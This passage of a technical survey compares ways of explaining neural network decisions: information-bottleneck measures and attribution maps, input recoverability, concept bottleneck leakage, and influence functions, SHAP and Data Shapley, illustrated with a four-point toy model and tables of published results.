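They count a model as optimally compressed when it has as much information about the output as about the input, a ratio of 1. As they acknowledge, this limit is generally looser than the true bottleneck curve, which they could not compute for the largest vocabularies. In the previous section's example, merging the first two of the three symptoms keeps 0.92 bits about the symptom and 0.408 bits about the disease. The ratio is only 0.44, yet this is close to the best trade-off available. A low ratio may therefore reflect the difficulty of the prediction rather than poor compression. Nor does a ratio of 1 always indicate a good representation, since a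 copy of the label that is sometimes erased at random also achieves it.

The limit has a further problem when the input is a single token. The data processing inequality keeps the ratio at or below 1 only if the representation depends on that input alone, but a language model's activations depend on all the preceding text. After "The capital of France is", the activations may contain a lot of information about the next word, "Paris", and little about the current word, "is". Output information could therefore exceed the information about the current token without violating the inequality, so a ratio near 1 has no special meaning here. Longer contexts reduce the problem but make the estimates noisier, and with four tokens some models appear to cross the limit.

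The estimator also measures only the directions of activations. If training made every vector for one token ten times as long, the estimate would not change, though later layers might respond differently. Conklin and colleagues cite work suggesting that length mainly reflects how common a word is. They also say that their figures are meant for comparing models on the same text, not for estimating the true entropy. A fall in the measured information may thus be another case of activations moving closer together, as in the small networks that Goldfeld and colleagues studied.

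Finally, the link with performance is only a correlation. The 47 models differ in their data, training methods and age as well as in their compression, and models from the same family resemble each other. Conklin and colleagues also adjust for the number of parameters, but this leaves most of these differences in place. A stronger test would change only how much a model compresses and measure whether its performance changes. They suggest using the ratio to decide when to stop training, which would be a useful test of its value, but they have not tried it.

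### Recovering a layer's input from its output

Another way to find out what a layer discards is to try to reconstruct its input. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, did this for nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. A convolutional layer processes its input one small patch at a time, so they collected 40,000 patches for each layer and fitted a linear formula that predicts each patch from the layer's output. They then tested the formula on new patches and calculated

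recoverability = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the patches)

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the formula does no better than always guessing the average patch.

In the four-point model, the best linear guess from the score sets both x₁ and x₂ to half their sum, so recoverability is 1/2. Changing w₁ to 0.501 raises I(X;T) from 1.5 to 2 bits but leaves recoverability at almost exactly 1/2. Recoverability is therefore a form of usable information. It ignores differences too small for a simple decoder to exploit, so it avoids the problem that makes mutual information infinite or constant.

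In seven of the nine networks, recoverability fell from about 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last, counting only layers whose patches are larger than a single position. It fell only to 0.66 in MobileNetV2, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose from 0.49 to 0.79 at the last such layer. The fall was more closely related to the shape of the layers than to their depth. Spiridonov and colleagues counted the independent directions needed to describe 98 per cent of the variation in a layer's input and divided this by the number of output channels. Recoverability was consistently lower where this ratio was higher, because these layers had to fit more variation into fewer numbers.

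To separate the effect of training from that of the architecture, they replaced each layer's weights with random ones and repeated the measurement on the same patches. They also included four more networks trained on smaller images, making 13 in all. The trained weights preserved less of the input than random weights in 10 of the 13, but the average difference was small, ranging from −0.10 in AlexNet to +0.04 in one ResNet-18. Most of what a layer discards is therefore due to its design and the input it receives rather than its training.

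A small average change can result from larger effects that cancel. Recoverability rose in 11 of the 13 networks when Spiridonov and colleagues gave random weights the same directions as the trained ones, but fell in all 13 when they instead made the units active as rarely as in the trained network. Training seems to make layers better at picking up the main variation in their input, while making them respond to less of that input.

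Recoverability has its own limits as a measure of compression. It gives more weight to features that vary a lot, whether or not they matter for the label, and a more flexible decoder can often recover more. It also compares each layer with the layer before, not with the original image, so a layer can have a recoverability of nearly 1 even if earlier layers have discarded most of the image.

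## Can an information bottleneck explain a single decision?

An information bottleneck can show which parts of an input a network doesn't need to reach a given decision, but it cannot show that the network ignored those parts when it ran normally. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) introduced the method, information bottleneck attribution, in *Restricting the Flow*. They take a trained image classifier, leave its weights unchanged, and add as much noise to one layer as they can without changing the decision. The method marks a place as important if the classifier needs a clean signal there to reach the same decision.

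### From one image to a map in bits

Mutual information is an average over inputs, and bottleneck attribution uses only the term of that average that belongs to the image in question.

The first step is to pick a layer whose activations still correspond to places in the image, and to record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each activation over many images. The bottleneck then replaces each activation R with

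Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

where ε is random noise from a normal distribution with the same μ and σ. Each activation has its own λ. At λ = 1 it passes through unchanged, and at λ = 0 the next layer receives only noise.

A program fits the λs to the image by minimising

L = L_CE + β L_I

L_CE is the classification loss, which rises as the probability of the target class falls, and L_I measures how much information gets through. As in the variational bottleneck, Schulz and colleagues replace the true distribution of Z over all images, p(z), with a simpler one, q, which treats every activation as independent and normal with its own μ and σ:

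I(R;Z) = average of D[p(z|r), q(z)] − D[p(z), q(z)] ≤ average of D[p(z|r), q(z)] = L_I

A divergence is never negative, so leaving out the second one can only make the estimate too high. For an activation that lies s standard deviations from its mean, the divergence in bits is

log₂(1/(1 − λ)) + [(1 − λ)² + λ²s² − 1] / (2 ln 2)

The fit starts with every λ at about 0.993 and takes ten gradient steps. Each step uses ten copies of the image with different noise, so one map takes 100 runs of the network. Schulz and colleagues also blur the λs across neighbouring positions, because layers that skip positions would otherwise leave a grid pattern. To draw the map, they add up the bits at each position and stretch the result to the size of the image. In a photograph of monkeys, the faces scored up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree close to zero.

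The four-point model has no hidden layer, so the noise has to go on the inputs x₁ and x₂, which each have a mean and standard deviation of 1/2. Squared error replaces L_CE. At (1,1) with β = 0.034, the best λ is 3/4 for both features, and each feature gets 1.73 bits. The model's average score under this noise is 5/8, which still gives the decision 1.

A feature that is either 0 or 1 can carry at most 1 bit, so a score of 1.73 bits is too high. With β ten times as large, λ falls to about 1/4 and each feature scores only 0.15 bits. Schulz and colleagues argue that bits provide an absolute scale for comparing models and inputs. Such comparisons must at least use the same β, since changing β alone moves each feature's score from 1.73 to 0.15 bits for the same prediction.

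### What a score of zero means

A score of zero means that noise has completely replaced the activations at that position. If the network still predicts the target class, the prediction does not require any information from that position. This holds even if the bound is loose, because the true information lies between zero and the bound. A loose bound can, however, make positive scores much too high, especially where neighbouring activations carry the same information and the bound counts it twice.

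The conclusion depends on the noisy network still making the decision. With the larger β, the four-point model's average score falls to 3/8, below the threshold. Both features then score close to zero, even though they are the only features the model uses. Similarly, in ResNet-50, an image classifier, the largest β that Schulz and colleagues report cut accuracy from 76 to 43 per cent.

Schulz and colleagues point out that a zero also does not mean that the network ignores the region when no noise is added. In the film review that needs only one of "superb" and "wonderful", the bottleneck can replace "wonderful" with noise as long as "superb" gets through, although the two words matter equally. In *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022), Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues describe the method as keeping the smallest region that preserves the predictive information, and argue that interchangeable features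 should get equal credit.

The noise may also give later layers patterns of activation that no image would produce. It matches the mean and spread of each activation separately, but an equal mixture of signal and noise has only half the usual variance, and independent noise breaks the correlations between neighbouring activations. A region that the network doesn't need when noise is added might therefore still be necessary in the original network.

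Finally, fitting the bottleneck to a target class biases the map towards evidence for that class. With a moderate β, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.0 to 98.4 per cent because the bottleneck had learned to remove evidence against the correct label. For more than a fifth of the images, the map therefore showed evidence for a label the network had not originally predicted. Using the network's own prediction as the target avoids this, but the map still leaves out evidence against that prediction. *AttributionLab* (2023) tested the method on networks in which the researchers knew which features mattered. The method was relatively faithful at finding features that raised the output but could not show those that lowered it.

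### Tests against other methods

Schulz and colleagues compared their maps with those of other attribution methods on ResNet-50 and VGG-16. They used two tests, and a higher score is better in both. In the degradation test, they replaced image tiles with a constant value, once starting with the highest-scored tiles and once with the lowest, and measured the area between the two resulting curves of the network's output. In the box test, they took as many top-scored pixels as there were in a box around the object and measured the share that fell inside the box.

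| Method | Degradation, ResNet-50 | Degradation, VGG-16 | Box, ResNet-50 | Box, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.420 | 0.372 | 0.396 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.510 | 0.465 | 0.399 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.555 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| Information bottleneck | 0.572 | 0.582 | 0.620 | 0.593 |

Grad-CAM weights the activations of a late layer by their gradients, and the guided version combines this with a modified backward pass. These were strong results in 2020, but neither test is a clean measure of faithfulness. Schulz and colleagues tuned their own method's settings for the best degradation score but ran the other methods with their designers' suggested settings. The box test assumes that the network relies on the object. Schulz and colleagues note that a network might recognise a locomotive by its tracks,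 and a faithful map would then score badly.

### Transformers and vision-language models

In *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020) applied the same formula to BERT, a language model, and added up the bits for each token. They then deleted the top 11 per cent of tokens and measured how far the probability of the target class fell. On film reviews it fell by 0.229 with the bottleneck, 0.090 with integrated gradients and 0.038 with LIME. On news articles the bottleneck did slightly worse than the other two, with a fall of 0.029 compared with 0.036 for integrated gradients and 0.033 for LIME.

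The results also depended on the layer. For film reviews, layers 1, 8 and 9 gave the best scores. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, found the same problem in image models. No layer was best for most images. For one decision, an early layer's map highlighted a barrel, while later layers' maps highlighted parts of some wheels. They share one λ for each image patch across several layers, so the method discards a patch only if none of those layers needs it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, instead move the bottleneck to the input, which gives a sharper map.

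CLIP, a vision-language model, scores how well an image matches a caption, so there is no class label for the bottleneck to preserve information about. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023) introduced M2IB, which uses the caption as the target when explaining the image and the image as the target when explaining the caption.

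Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, object that M2IB gives different maps from run to run, depends heavily on β and cannot give negative scores. Their version, NIB, removes the noise. It multiplies all the activations z in a layer by a single λ, raises λ from 0 to 1, and adds up each activation's effect on the match score S:

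attribution of zᵢ = zᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂S(λz)/∂zᵢ dλ

This is the formula for integrated gradients, applied to a hidden layer with a baseline of zero. It fixes all three faults, but the scores are no longer in bits, and a score of zero no longer means that the network reached its decision without the activation.

The most recent version, by Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, deals with captions that do not match the image. An ordinary bottleneck highlights something even when the caption is about something else entirely. TIB predicts how unreliable each pair is and reduces the pressure to fit the unreliable ones. Huang and colleagues compared methods by overlap, the area shared by the map and the true object as a percentage of the area covered by either:

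| Method | Type | Matching caption | Altered caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIB | Bottleneck | 16.3 | 11.8 |
| M2IB | Bottleneck | 14.2 | 8.7 |
| FIxLIP | Game theory | 13.8 | 8.6 |
| Grad-ECLIP | Gradients | 13.5 | 8.3 |
| NIB | Bottleneck without noise | 12.0 | 7.1 |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients | 8.9 | 5.4 |

The bottleneck has lost most of the large lead it had in 2020. M2IB is ahead of FIxLIP by much less than its own variation between runs, and all the overlaps are low. The ranking also changes with the test. Zhu and colleagues measured how much the match score dropped when only the top-scored parts of a caption remained, and NIB did far better than M2IB, with 0.27 against 1.71. Huang and colleagues used the same kind of measure on captions from the same collection, and M2IB did better, with 0.90 against 1.13 for NIB.

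None of these maps shows how the highlighted parts work together. The survey *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) notes that bottleneck attribution measures how much information reaches the output but not what kind, for example whether it comes from the image alone or only from the image and text in combination.

### Bottlenecks that people can read

Another approach is to train the network with a bottleneck from the start. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) does this for image transformers by limiting the information that attention can pass between patches. A concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, has a bottleneck that people can read. One part of the network predicts concepts that people have labelled, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and another predicts the bird's species from those concepts alone. A user can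 correct a wrong concept and see whether the answer changes.

These explanations can fail through leakage, which occurs when the concept values carry information that the concept names don't describe. Suppose a network gives "red wing" a value of 0.91 for one species and 0.93 for another. Both values mean the wing is red, but the next part of the network can use the difference to tell the species apart. If it does, the listed concepts are not the real basis for the decision.

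Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, try to prevent this by adding a penalty on the information that the concepts C carry about the input:

loss = label loss + concept loss + β I(X;C)

The concept loss preserves the named information, so the penalty should mainly remove the rest. These are their results on CUB, a collection of bird photographs. Hard concepts are 0 or 1, and soft concepts are probabilities. The last two rows show more recent designs. The leakage score measures unwanted information within individual concepts.

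| Model | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, with penalty | Leakage, plain | Leakage, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concepts, parts trained independently | 64.4% | 69.1% | 3.77 | 3.69 |
| Soft concepts, parts trained jointly | 70.8% | 72.6% | 4.69 | 2.00 |
| IntCEM | 75.9% | 77.3% | 8.74 | 6.07 |
| AR-CBM | 76.1% | 77.4% | 3.90 | 2.72 |

The penalty improved accuracy for every model on CUB, but a network without a concept layer reached 91.9 per cent. On aPY, a dataset of varied objects, it raised the soft, jointly trained model's accuracy from 79.7 to 86.0 per cent, close to the unrestricted network's 86.6. On AwA2, a dataset of animals, four of the seven models improved slightly and three got slightly worse.

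Much of the leakage also remained. A second score, which measures unwanted information spread across the whole set of concepts, fell only from 66.3 to 62.3 for the soft, jointly trained model. But correcting the concepts became more useful. Accuracy rose steadily with each group of concepts that Galliamov and colleagues corrected, whereas the plain soft model's accuracy sometimes fell partway through.

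It is less clear that compression caused these improvements. The table's largest accuracy gain came with almost no change in leakage, and a test of six values of β was inconclusive. In some cases the plain models carried less information about the input than the penalised ones. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that the plain models had compressed too much and lost useful details. If so, the total I(X;C) is a poor guide to leakage, just as I(X;T) is a poor guide to accuracy.

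### Irrelevant information in the output

Even a network's output can contain information that is irrelevant to its answer. Fedzechkina and colleagues trained probes on vision-language models' scores for the next token. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on the "yes" and "no" scores identified the size of the object in question 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy rose to 73 per cent when the probe used the few dozen highest scores, as many as the model has layers. A probe on the best internal layer reached 89 per cent.

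The scores also contained information unrelated to the question. In ordinary photographs, a probe on the top few hundred scores was 92 per cent accurate at detecting whether a person was present, compared with 94 per cent for a probe on the best internal layer. A probe on the "yes" and "no" scores alone did no better than chance. The top 20 scores, which many commercial services reveal, were enough to recover several of the attributes more often than chance. Some probes beat chance after training on only 100 queries.

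Fedzechkina and colleagues report that this extra information did not in practice change the probability of "yes" or "no". It would therefore be a mistake to assume that everything a narrow layer encodes is a reason for the decision. To find out whether a detail such as an object's material mattered, a researcher has to change it in the picture, or overwrite the activations that encode it, and check whether the answer changes.

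## How do the three explanations of one decision relate?

Influence functions, SHAP and the information bottleneck each give a correct answer about the score f(1,1) = 3/4, but the answers are largely independent, so knowing one doesn't determine the other two.

| | Influence function | SHAP | Information bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Removing (1,1) lowers the score by 3/16; removing any other point raises it by 1/16 (true changes: 3/4 and 1/4) | 1/4 from x₁ and 1/4 from x₂, added to an average of 1/4 | The score carries 1.5 bits about the input and 0.81 bits about the label |
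| What varies | The weight of one training point | Which features are known | The input |
| What stays fixed | The other training points, the training method and the test input | The trained model, the test input and the background data | The trained model |
| Unit | Same as the score | Same as the score | Bits |
| Access needed | Training data, parameters and gradients | Background data and the ability to run the model | A layer's activations for many inputs, with labels |
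| Assumption most often broken | Training ended at a single minimum | Known and filled-in features make a realistic input | The information is finite and depends on the weights |

The bottleneck's figures are averages, so they would be the same for f(0,0). The influence column depends on details its formula leaves out. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that a training point's influence can change with the network's architecture, the training algorithm and even the random seed.

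Access often limits the choice of method. An outside auditor who can only submit inputs and read scores can compute SHAP values but not the other two explanations. Even with full access, influence functions can be hard to compute for a language model, because a single training gradient can have billions of entries. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several gradient-based methods in *dattri-LLM* on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four GPUs, although each speed test covered only 512 training sequences.

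### Changing one answer but not another

Each row below alters the four-point example in a different way, but f(1,1) is always 3/4.

| Version | Predicted effect of removing (1,1) | SHAP values of x₁ and x₂ | Information about the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −3/16 | 1/4 and 1/4 | 1.5 bits |
| Labels equal to the model's own outputs | 0 | 1/4 and 1/4 | 1.5 bits |
| x₁ − x₂ added to every label | −3/16 | 3/4 and −1/4 | 2 bits |
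| Program reports 9/8 − f/2 instead of f | +3/32 | −1/8 and −1/8 | 1.5 bits |

If the labels had been −1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4, least squares would have produced the same model with no errors. Every training gradient would then be zero, and so would every influence. Retraining without any one point would also leave the model unchanged, because the other three determine the same formula.

Adding x₁ − x₂ to the labels changes the fitted model to −1/4 + 3x₁/2 − x₂/2. The influences don't change, because they depend only on the errors and the inputs, and the errors stay the same. The SHAP values do change, and since all four scores now differ from one another, the information about the input rises to 2 bits.

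In the last row, the three output values become 5/4, 1 and 3/4. Mutual information depends only on which inputs share a value, so any three distinct values would give 1.5 bits. But 3/4 is now below the average output of 1, so both SHAP values are negative.

One method's result can't confirm another's. If SHAP attributes a decision to a feature that the most influential training examples also have, the two results are consistent, but each still needs to be tested separately.

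### Data Shapley

The most direct link between influence and SHAP is that the leave-one-out effect is one term in a Shapley value. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) applies the formula behind SHAP values with training points as the players. Each group S is a set of training points, and its payoff is the performance of a model trained only on S. When S contains every other point, what the remaining point adds is its leave-one-out effect, counted as a gain. This term has a weight of 1/n, where n is the number of training points. The other terms measure what the point adds to smaller training sets.

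The payoff can also be the score f(1,1). When a subset has too few points to determine the three parameters, we use the solution that gradient descent reaches from zero. Without (1,1), every label is 0 and so is the score. With (1,1) and at most two other points, the model fits its training data exactly and the score is 1. With all four points, the score is 3/4. The point (1,1) therefore adds 1 if it joins first, second or third, and 3/4 if it joins last, which gives it a value of 15/16. Each of the others adds −1/4 if it joins last and nothing otherwise, so its value is −1/16. The four values add up to 3/4, the score with all four points.

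The leave-one-out gains are 3/4 for (1,1) and −1/4 for each of the others. They correctly predict the effect of a deletion, but they add up to zero, so they can't be shares of the score.

The difference matters most when training points can replace one another. When the labels equal the model's own outputs, every leave-one-out effect is zero, but the Data Shapley value of (1,1) is 17/36, or about 0.47. A training point can therefore have zero influence because the model would have learned the same thing from the other data.

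Ghorbani and Zou also found that Data Shapley needed the fewest inspections to detect wrong labels on three datasets, each with a different model. Leave-one-out effects worked reasonably well for logistic regression but were close to random for the other two models. Part of Data Shapley's advantage may come from averaging over many training runs, since a single leave-one-out comparison is often mostly noise.

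Exact Data Shapley values require training on every subset of the data, and even estimates take many training runs. They also describe what the training procedure produces on average, not the particular network someone wants to explain. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid both problems by treating each training step as a separate game. To a first approximation, the credit that a training point z earns at step t for lowering the test loss is

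η_t ∇L(z_test, θ_t)ᵀ ∇L(z, θ_t)

where η_t is the step size. Linearity allows them to add up the credit from all the steps. When they trained GPT-2, the first-order estimate of the change in loss at each step was usually within 10 per cent of the true change. About 16 per cent of the training text from the Pile, a collection that its makers had already cleaned, received negative values. Removing that text made training faster and improved the model.

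The method requires the test data to be available before training starts, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out. According to *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026), its original derivation also assumes stochastic gradient descent and doesn't carry over directly to Adam, a widely used alternative.

In-run values also don't predict the effect of deletion. Suppose training on the four-point data continues after the model has converged, with half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1. Each further step credits (1,1) with raising f(1,1) by about 0.019 and (0,0) with raising it by about 0.006, and credits (0,1) and (1,0) with lowering it by 0.0125 each. These effects cancel, so the model no longer changes, but the accumulated credits keep growing. Eventually the total credit of (0,0) for the score becomes positive, even though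 deleting it and retraining would raise the score.

### Shapley values in bits

Shapley values can also divide information instead of the model's output. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara et al., 2023) gives an example in which one feature sets the average outcome and another sets how widely outcomes vary around it. Ordinary SHAP gives all the credit to the first feature, although a user would need the second to know how far to trust the prediction.

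One possible payoff is the negative of the number of extra bits needed to describe the label when only some features are known. In the four-point data, the label at (1,1) is 1. With no features known, that label has probability 1/4 and takes 2 bits to describe. With one feature known, it has probability 1/2 and takes 1 bit, and with both known it takes none. Each feature therefore gets 1 bit. The total is 2 bits for (1,1) and 0.415 bits for each of the other inputs. The average over the four inputs is 0.81 bits, which is the mutual information between the input and the label. The model's score carries the same amount of information about the label, so this payoff splits one of the bottleneck's figures by input and by feature.

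Watson and colleagues also propose using the fall in the label's entropy as the payoff. At (1,1), the entropy is 0.81 bits with neither feature known, 1 bit with one known and zero with both. Learning the first feature therefore raises the entropy by 0.19 bits and learning the second lowers it by 1 bit, so each feature gets 0.41 bits when averaged over both orders. The earlier payoff is also in bits, but it measures how much a feature helps to predict the actual label, while this one measures how much the feature reduces uncertainty. Neither payoff measures what information a hidden layer keeps.

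Influence has a link to information too. Harutyunyan, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating informativeness of samples with Smooth Unique Information*, ask how much information a training point supplies to the network's predictions that the other points don't. Without noise the answer can be infinite, as in the bottleneck, so they add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the predictions. Their measure, an upper bound on this information, is

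average over inputs of (change in score when the point is removed)² / (2σ²)

This is a squared leave-one-out effect in units of information. For the four-point model with σ = 1/2, it is 0.54 bits for every training point. The values are equal even though (1,1) has three times as much effect on f(1,1) as any other point, because the measure covers all inputs and does not depend on the direction of each change.

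### Features inside training examples

SHAP can show that a model relied on stripes to recognise a zebra, but not which training images led it to do so. An influence function can identify a training image without showing which part of it mattered. Bacha and George (2025) combine the two questions in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*. They score each training image by how closely its gradient matches the test image's gradient in direction. They then differentiate this score with respect to the training image's pixels to map the regions that matter for that test image.

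They also show how to make the split exactly in linear regression. The prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, and each weight can be divided among the features of its training point. In the four-point model, only (1,1) has a nonzero label, so it accounts for the whole score of 3/4. Its x₁ and x₂ contribute 1/2 each, and the constant contributes −1/4.

The influence function assigns some effect to the other three points as well. The two results are consistent because the weighted sum measures the effect of setting a point's label to zero while keeping its input in the training set, whereas the influence function estimates the effect of deleting the point.

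Bacha and George tested their method on a classifier of sheep and cows. They added a red square to the training images of sheep but not to the test images, and the network often mistook test sheep for cows. For one such error, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep. It could not have highlighted a square because the test image had none. The most influential training images showed sheep with red squares, and the method's maps highlighted the squares.

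Their numerical check is narrower. They took one more training step on an image with only its top-ranked pixels kept, then compared this with a step on the same image with random pixels kept. When they kept 20 per cent of the pixels, the test loss fell by 0.078 with the top-ranked pixels and rose by 0.083 with the random ones. This shows that the maps find pixels with an immediate effect on the loss, but not that those pixels shaped the original training.

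*DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) links the features of the test image to those of the training images. It replaces the network's last layer with a support vector machine, whose output is a sum over a limited number of training examples. The sum is easy to trace, but it explains the support vector machine, which may weigh the training examples differently from the original layer.

### Is attribution a single problem?

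Zhang and colleagues argue that researchers should treat the attribution of outputs to features, training data and internal components as one problem. Their main evidence is a table that sorts methods by technique. Three techniques appear for all three targets: Shapley values (as SHAP, Data Shapley and Neuron Shapley), adding up gradients along a path, and linear approximation. Other techniques have gaps. For example, they list no method that uses the Hessian to attribute outputs to components, and they suggest looking for new methods in such gaps.

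Because the methods share techniques, some lessons about one also apply to another. For example, removing one training point or feature at a time undervalues duplicates, and Shapley values help in both cases.

The case for a common theory is weaker. Zhang and colleagues describe eight feature attribution methods as ways of fitting a simple function to the model near one input. They only hypothesize that something similar may hold for data and component attribution. They also acknowledge the view that the three fields have benefited from developing separately.

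*2D-Shapley* (Liu, Just and colleagues, 2023) values training examples and features jointly by giving a value to every cell in a table of training data. The values in a row add up to the value of that training example, and the values in a column add up to the value of that feature. A feature's value here is its contribution to the performance of models trained with and without it, whereas SHAP explains one prediction of a fixed, trained model. The two methods can therefore rank the same features differently, even though both use the Shapley formula.

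*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) splits a prediction among training examples, parameters and training steps, but not input features. With a fine enough calculation, its formula reproduced every classification decision of three small networks. The formula adds up gradient products along the training run, so in the four-point model its shares would keep growing after convergence, as the in-run values do. Even when the shares add up exactly to the prediction, they don't necessarily show what would happen if someone removed a training example.

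Even methods with the same target can measure different things. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) considers systems whose behaviour affects the data they learn from next. It argues that papers in this area usually differ in which change they study, not in how well they estimate its effect. An analyst has to specify what to remove, what happens to later data and which outcome to measure, and none of these choices determines the others. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reaches a similar conclusion about features and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind a result.

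Zhang and colleagues are therefore right that the techniques belong together, but their proposal unifies how the scores are calculated more than what they mean.

### Choosing a method and checking its answer

Self-influence, the effect of a training example on its own loss, is a useful first check for a suspected labelling error. Zhu and Cangelosi explain that this effect tends to be strong for a mislabelled example because little else in the data supports its label. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) reports that influence scores found over 90 per cent of the wrong labels planted in MNIST and falsely flagged less than 1 per cent of the correct ones. The scores separated wrong labels from correct ones less clearly on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays.

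Even at the MNIST rates, if 100 labels out of 10,000 were wrong, the method would flag about 90 wrong labels and up to 99 correct ones. An expert should therefore check the flagged examples, mixed with randomly chosen ones, without knowing which are which. Researchers can then test whether the errors caused a particular decision by correcting them, retraining several networks and comparing these with several trained on the original labels.

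An explanation of a refused loan should start with SHAP and compare the applicant with people the lender approved. Suppose the lender uses the four-point model, approves scores above 1/2, and refuses an applicant at (0,1), whose score is 1/4. With (1,1) as the baseline, SHAP assigns −1/2 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, so x₁ accounts for the whole difference. With all four inputs as background, the values are −1/4 and +1/4, which correctly compare the applicant with the average but are less useful to the applicant.

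The lender can check this by running the model again with x₁ changed to 1. The score rises to 3/4, and the model approves the loan. In a real case, the lender should also change any inputs that would change along with x₁. If the refusal seems to reflect biased past decisions, influence functions can help find the training records that led to it, and retraining without those records would test whether they did.

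When a model may rely on the wrong cue, the best starting point depends on whether the cue appears in the input. If it does, SHAP or another feature attribution method may be enough. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) studied film reviews containing numerical ratings, which a classifier used as a shortcut. Integrated gradients put a rating among the top five tokens for 78 per cent of the test reviews. Methods that also traced influence to words in the training reviews scored between 48 and 99 per cent, so adding the training data didn't always help.

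If the cue is missing from the input, as the red square was, it can be found only in the training data, and training feature attribution is the better place to start. In either case, researchers can test the cue by editing it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues replaced the ratings with ones at the opposite extreme, and 38 per cent of the predictions flipped. A researcher could similarly add the red square to test images of cows and count how many the network then classifies as sheep. Retraining without the squares would show whether they caused the original mistakes.
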